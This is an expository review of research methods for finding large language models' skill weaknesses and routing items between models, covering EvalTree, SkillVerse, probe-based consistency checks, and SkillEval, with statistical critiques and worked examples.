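*EvalTree*, a 2025 paper from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, criticises the skill paper for sorting items into a single level of categories, which can be too broad for a precise diagnosis or too specific to give a general picture. It also points out that researchers had supported such methods only with examples and had never compared them quantitatively.

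Skill-slices cover both broad and narrow skills, so the objection that they use a single level is only partly fair. But the skill paper doesn't record how these skills fit together. A reader who sees a low score on a broad slice therefore has to work out which narrower slices are responsible.

*EvalTree* builds that record in four steps:

1. A model (GPT-4o mini by default) reads each question with its solution and writes one phrase describing the capability it needs.
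2. A second model computes a text embedding of each phrase.
3. A clustering program splits the items into between two and ten groups, choosing the number that separates them best, then splits each group again, and so on down to single items.
4. Working back up, the model writes a description of each group that covers all the groups inside it.

Each group is a node of the tree. To find weaknesses, an evaluator picks a threshold accuracy *τ* and runs a binomial test at each node. If the model got *k* of the node's *n* items right, the test computes the probability of getting *k* or fewer right with a true accuracy of *τ*:

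*P* = Σ C(*n*, *i*) *τ*ⁱ (1 − *τ*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, for *i* from 0 to *k*

The node passes as a possible weakness if *P* is below 0.05. If *τ* is 60% and the node has 20 items, seven right answers are few enough to pass (*P* ≈ 0.02), but eight are not (*P* ≈ 0.06). The program reports a node only if all its direct children with at least 20 items also pass. Otherwise it looks further down the tree, so it doesn't report "algebra" when the model handles the four basic operations well and only struggles with abstract algebra.

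The test accounts for sample size less crudely than a fixed minimum of 100 items does, but it doesn't correct for running many tests. If a model's true accuracy were exactly *τ* at 200 nodes, up to ten of them would pass by chance. The EvalTree researchers acknowledge this and suggest allowing for it when choosing *τ*. With skill-slices, a question that needs both chart reading and algebra can count fully towards both, but a tree of this kind doesn't allow that because it puts each item in only one place at each level.

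The researchers dealt better with the problem of picking out extremes, because they looked for weaknesses in one part of a benchmark and measured them on another. For MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, they used 4,000 items to find weaknesses and 1,000 to measure them. On the held-out items of both MATH and a collection of real chatbot requests, accuracy or win rate was lower on the weaknesses found by the tree than on those found by two rival methods, TextDiff and QualEval. The researchers also invented results for a hypothetical model with ten planted weaknesses, and the tree usually recovered these more accurately than the other two methods did.

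The researchers also used the weaknesses to choose training data. On MATH, training on synthetic problems aimed at the weaknesses raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model, 2.5 times as much as training on problems generated from a general description of mathematical ability. This is some of the best evidence that a list of weaknesses is useful to a developer. The researchers didn't include skill-slices among the rival methods, so the result doesn't show that trees work better than skill-slices.

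On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, GPT-4 ranked below much weaker models on a group of requests about communicating in sensitive contexts. The researchers read the requests and found that GPT-4 ranked low because many of them were toxic and voters tended to prefer models that complied over models that refused.

*SkillVerse* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2025) also builds a tree, but from criticism of the models' answers. A judge model comments on each answer, and a program breaks the comments into short statements that a model succeeded, partly succeeded or failed at a specific task. The program then groups similar tasks and computes a success rate for each group. This works for open-ended requests with no answer key, but the results depend on how reliable the judge is. The judge was mostly Gemini 1.5 Pro, and its verdicts on 1,000 pairs of answers correlated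 with GPT-4o's at 0.65.

Tian and colleagues compared the same three models and found GPT-4o the best at mathematical proofs, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet led in coding and data visualisation. This doesn't contradict GPT-4o's weak mathematics results in the skill paper, because writing a proof is a different task from answering a multiple-choice question, but it is another reason not to treat "mathematics" as a single ability. Using the tree to choose worked examples for a model's prompt improved results by 25% relative to a standard selection method.

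## Testing whether skill scores predict performance

Most test items require several skills, so a model can do badly on one skill's slice because it lacks another skill those items need. Suppose a model knows every musical interval but misreads the notes in 40% of images. It will get only about 60% of interval questions right. Its accuracy will be about equally low on the "interval identification" and "note identification" slices, so slice accuracy alone can't show which skill it lacks.

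### Probe questions

Moayeri and colleagues try to separate skills like these with probe questions, which test one step of a solution at a time. GPT-4o turns the conclusion of a step, such as "The notes are B and E", into a question ("What are the notes?"). They tested 60 skills this way: the 20 with the lowest slice accuracies, the 20 with the highest and 20 from the middle. Each skill had 20 probes, and three models answered each probe five times, for a total of 18,000 answers.

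The probes have no answer key. GPT-4o's conclusion can't serve as one because it may be wrong, as it is here. The team therefore measures inconsistency, the share of a skill's 20 probes on which a model contradicts itself, with GPT-4o judging whether the answers conflict. A contradiction proves an error, since two incompatible answers can't both be right. (This assumes a clear question and a competent judge. "On the left" and "behind the bus" may both be correct.)

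Consistent answers prove much less, because a model that gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time has a 77% chance of giving it five times in a row. Moayeri and coauthors acknowledge that they can't detect a repeated error, so they vary the wording to make repetition less likely. For example, they include pairs of yes-or-no questions about opposite claims, so a model that always answers yes contradicts itself.

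Models contradicted themselves more often on skills with low slice accuracy. The correlation was −0.675, but it would probably be weaker across all 332 skills, because the researchers deliberately picked skills with extreme scores, and a wider spread of scores strengthens a correlation. If slice accuracies follow a bell curve and the relationship is linear, the correlation for the full set would be about −0.5. That is still useful agreement between two quite different measurements, especially as 20 probes give only a rough inconsistency rate. On three skills (identifying musical notes, telling where someone is looking and counting objects), all three models contradicted themselves on more than half the probes.

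The researchers suggest using both measures to diagnose weak skills. An evaluator would probe only the skills with low slice accuracy, because probing takes many more model calls. Low accuracy with frequent contradictions would indicate a real weakness, while low accuracy with consistent answers would suggest that another skill is causing the errors. In the music example, the model should contradict itself about the notes but not about the interval. This works only if the interval probe includes the notes. If the probe is only "What is the interval?", the model has to read the notes again, and the probe no longer isolates the skill.

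Moayeri and colleagues only sketch this procedure. It relies on their assumption that a weak skill always lowers slice accuracy, but accuracy could stay high if the slice is full of easy items. The bigger problem is that the procedure finds no weakness in a skill whenever the model makes the same mistake every time.

Such mistakes are common enough to matter. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, looked for wrong answers that a model repeated in all 15 further attempts. Across nine Qwen and Llama models, large models made these errors about as often as small ones, or slightly more often, but made far fewer errors that varied between attempts. The repeated errors also tended to differ between models. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated a wrong answer. This suggests an easy improvement to the probes.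 Since all three models already answer the same questions, an evaluator could also look for cases where two models are each consistent but disagree, because at least one of them must be wrong.

Written reasoning seems to make repeated errors more likely. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off. On competition mathematics problems, the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem matched rose from 30% to 49% when the larger model used reasoning. It rose in all ten pairings of model and benchmark. The models also made fewer errors with reasoning on, but the effect remained when Althoubi compared only problems that a model got wrong at least twice in each mode. Probes may therefore miss a larger share of errors in current reasoning models than in the models of 2024.

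Ranking models by their consistency is also risky. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, had ten models produce something with a given property and then judge whether it had that property. The models whose judgments agreed with their own output more often also reproduced more of the clinical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. This kind of consistency is different from repeating an answer, so the result may not apply to probes. Still, it is a reason to compare one model's inconsistency across skills and not to assume that the more consistent of two models is better.

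### From text to images

A skill score is more useful if it also holds for items of a different kind. To test whether it does, Moayeri and colleagues split each slice into text-only items from MMLU Pro and items from the image benchmarks. They computed each model's accuracy on both parts and compared the results across skills. The correlation was at least 0.79 for each of the three models, so a model that did well on a skill in text questions usually did well on it in questions with pictures too.

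However, this could happen simply because some skills are hard for every model. Here are invented accuracies for two models:

| Skill | Text, model A | Text, model B | Images, model A | Images, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading tables | 80% | 76% | 76% | 80% |
| Arithmetic | 70% | 74% | 74% | 70% |
| Geometry | 50% | 46% | 46% | 50% |
| Mechanics | 40% | 44% | 44% | 40% |

Each model's text and image accuracy have a correlation of 0.97. Yet the model that is better at a skill in text is always worse at it in images, so anyone who chose a model for image work by its text scores would always choose the worse one.

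The paper's main claim is that models have different strengths, and for that the differences between models have to transfer. One could test this by computing the gap between models separately for the text and image parts of each slice, then correlating the gaps. The paper doesn't report this. The result would almost certainly be below 0.79 even if the differences were real, because the gaps are small compared with the sampling error. With the figures assumed earlier for slices of 100 items (true gaps with a standard deviation of 6 points and a sampling error of 5.6), gaps that transferred perfectly would have a correlation of only

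6² / (6² + 5.6²) ≈ 0.53

The comparison is also limited to skills that occur in both kinds of item. Nearly all the law questions are in MMLU Pro, so it probably reveals little about legal skills, where the paper found some of its largest gaps.

### Routing each item to a model

Routing means choosing which of several models should answer each item. It tests the differences between models more directly, because switching between them doesn't help if they all have the same strengths.

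Moayeri and colleagues route an item by looking up each model's accuracy on the item's skills. They leave the item itself out of the calculation and ignore any skill with fewer than 100 other items. If no skills remain, they use Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Otherwise, each model's score is a weighted average of its slice accuracies *a*ₛ, with weights that are the inverse of the slice sizes *n*ₛ:

score = Σ(*a*ₛ / *n*ₛ) / Σ(1 / *n*ₛ)

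The model with the highest score answers the item. Suppose an item has two skills, with slices of 100 and 1,000 items. Model A gets 60% on the small slice and 75% on the large one, and model B gets 70% and 65%. The rule gives the small slice ten times the weight of the large one, so B scores 69.5%, A scores 61.4%, and B answers the item. With equal weights, they would tie at 67.5%.

The researchers weight small slices more because their skills are more specific to the item, but scores on small slices are also the least precise. B's 10-point lead on 100 items is only about one and a half standard errors, yet it outweighs an equal lead for A on 1,000 items. The researchers note that the rule also ignores differences in difficulty between items and any extra difficulty from combining skills.

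Even so, routing beat every individual model overall, by about 3 points. On MMLU Pro it scored 62.9%, 3.5 points above Gemini 1.5 Pro and 6.8 above GPT-4o. But GPT-4o did better than routing on five of the 12 benchmarks: MMBench, MMMU, MMVP, VibeEval and MMVet. The last three are the smallest of the 12, and on MMBench the difference was only 0.3 points.

How much of the overall gain comes from skills? Some models are simply better on some benchmarks, and a router could exploit that without any skill labels. The paper doesn't include this comparison, but its accuracies for each benchmark are enough to calculate it:

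| Method | Accuracy on 41,660 items |
|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 67.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 68.1% |
| GPT-4o | 68.1% |
| Best model for each benchmark, chosen with hindsight | 69.6% |
| Skill routing | 71.0% |

Knowing which benchmark an item came from is enough to get about half the gain. The remaining 1.4 points are too many to be sampling error, because the standard error of the difference would be under 0.4 points even if the two methods disagreed as often as their accuracies allow.

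Almost three quarters of those 1.4 points come from MMLU Pro. Gemini led on that benchmark despite its weakness in law, so a router could gain a good deal just by sending law questions to another model. MMLU Pro already labels its questions by subject, so choosing the best model for each subject would be a much tougher baseline that takes little extra work. Without that baseline, nobody can tell how much the detailed skill labels add.

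Moayeri and colleagues emphasise the gain on MMLU Pro as a sign that skill scores generalise, since most of the other items in the corpus have images. But the calculation for each question leaves out only that question. The other 12,031 MMLU Pro items stay in, and they make up nearly all of some slices, including the legal ones. A proper test of transfer would route MMLU Pro questions using scores from the image benchmarks alone.

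This router would make little sense as a product, because GPT-4o has to write out a solution to each item, including an answer, before the item has any skill labels. When Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4o on MMLU Pro with written reasoning, it scored almost 10 points higher than the router did. The prompts differed, but using the answer GPT-4o has already produced would probably work better than sending the question to another model for a brief one. The researchers present routing as a proof of concept, and it is more convincing as a test of the skill scores.

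Later work on routing has also found that broad categories account for much of the gain. In *LLMRouterBench*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared routers with the same kind of hindsight baseline, which uses the best model for each dataset. The leading routers came close to it, which the researchers take as a sign that the routers may mostly be distinguishing broad domains such as mathematics and code. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) tested small models and reports averages of 68.0% for the best single model, 71.9% for the best router and 73.1% for the best model per dataset. Skill routing, by contrast, beat its own hindsight baseline, though such a baseline is easier to beat when one benchmark mixes 14 subjects.

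In the same test, always choosing a model that answered correctly, when there was one, would have scored 91.6%. Some of this large apparent room for improvement is luck, because with 20 models answering, one will sometimes be right by chance. To reduce the effect of luck, Lee (2026), in *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, ran 14 recent models twice on 294 questions and counted an answer as correct only if it was right both times. The best single model failed on 29 questions that some other model got right. Assigning one fixed model to each of seven types of task recovered 21 of them. The study was small, and because Lee chose the assignments using the same questions, the share recovered on new questions would likely be lower.

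### A larger test with difficulty included

Slice accuracy also treats every item in a slice alike, so a model may seem worse at algebra than at geometry only because the algebra items are harder. *SkillEval*, which Arda and colleagues released in October 2026, tries to correct for this with a method from psychometrics, the science of measuring abilities. It covers 3,811 models and 9,523 items from five benchmarks, with labels for 100 skills.

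For every skill, the system estimates each model's mastery *θ* and each item's difficulty *d*, both between 0 and 1. It then computes

*α*(*θ* − *d*)

for each skill on the item's label list, where *α* is higher for items that separate strong models from weak ones more sharply. A small neural network turns the results into a probability of a correct answer, with its weights constrained so that greater mastery never lowers the probability. The system estimates *d* and *α* from an item's text, so it can also make predictions for items that no model has answered.

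Arda and colleagues tested it on 1,905 items whose answers they had kept out of training. Sending each item to the model with the highest predicted probability of answering correctly gave 65.7% accuracy, compared with 61.6% for the strongest single model. This is better evidence for routing by skill than the 2024 result, because no model has to solve an item before the system can route it.

But here too, much of the gain comes from knowing the benchmark. The results by benchmark include two fixed models, the strongest one in training and the one that a simpler psychometric method ranked first. Taking the better of these two on each benchmark gives 64.1%. Skill routing beats that by 1.6 points, or about 30 items. If the two approaches differed in outcome on a fifth of the items, the standard error would be about 1 point, so the lead could be due to chance. Choosing the best of all 3,811 models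 for each benchmark might do better still.

IRTNet, a less interpretable system, predicted individual answers to unseen items better than SkillEval. Given one correct and one incorrect answer, IRTNet assigned the higher probability to the correct one 75.4% of the time, against 72.2% for SkillEval. IRTNet describes each model with hundreds of unnamed numbers and can use all of them for every item, whereas SkillEval can use only the skills listed for that item. However, SkillEval's skill scores hardly changed when the researchers retrained the system, with a correlation of 0.96 between runs. IRTNet's numbers correlated at only 0.10 to 0.43, even after the researchers aligned the runs as well as possible. SkillEval was also better at routing, scoring 65.5% against IRTNet's 63.1% when averaged over three runs of each, perhaps because routing depends only on which model ranks first.

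Arda and colleagues also checked whether the skill scores are more than ordinary benchmark scores under new names. They asked whether models with higher mastery of a skill were more accurate on new items requiring it, after removing the effect of broader measures of accuracy:

| Accuracy removed | Remaining correlation |
|---|---|
| Overall | 0.35 |
| On each of the five benchmarks | 0.135 |
| On each of 38 subtasks within the benchmarks | 0.021 |

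Even the 0.35 is weaker evidence than it looks, because shuffling the skill labels among items within each benchmark still gave 0.22. The same shuffle gave about zero once benchmark accuracy was accounted for, so the 0.135 seems to reflect skills. But almost nothing remained after accounting for subtasks. Where a benchmark already has sensible subtasks, their scores may distinguish models nearly as well as skill scores do.

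Skill scores could still help predict results on a new benchmark, which has no subtask scores yet, but the evidence so far is poor. Arda and colleagues retrained the system without two benchmarks, MuSR, which tests multi-step reasoning, and IFEval, which tests whether models follow precise instructions. On MuSR, routing scored 47.0%, about the same as the strongest single model (46.7%). On IFEval, it scored 41.0%, below the 43.7% from choosing a model at random and far below the strongest model's 73.1%. Only 23% of the IFEval items involved a skill with no training items, so missing skills explain only part of this failure. The researchers advise users to include the target family of benchmarks in the system's training data.
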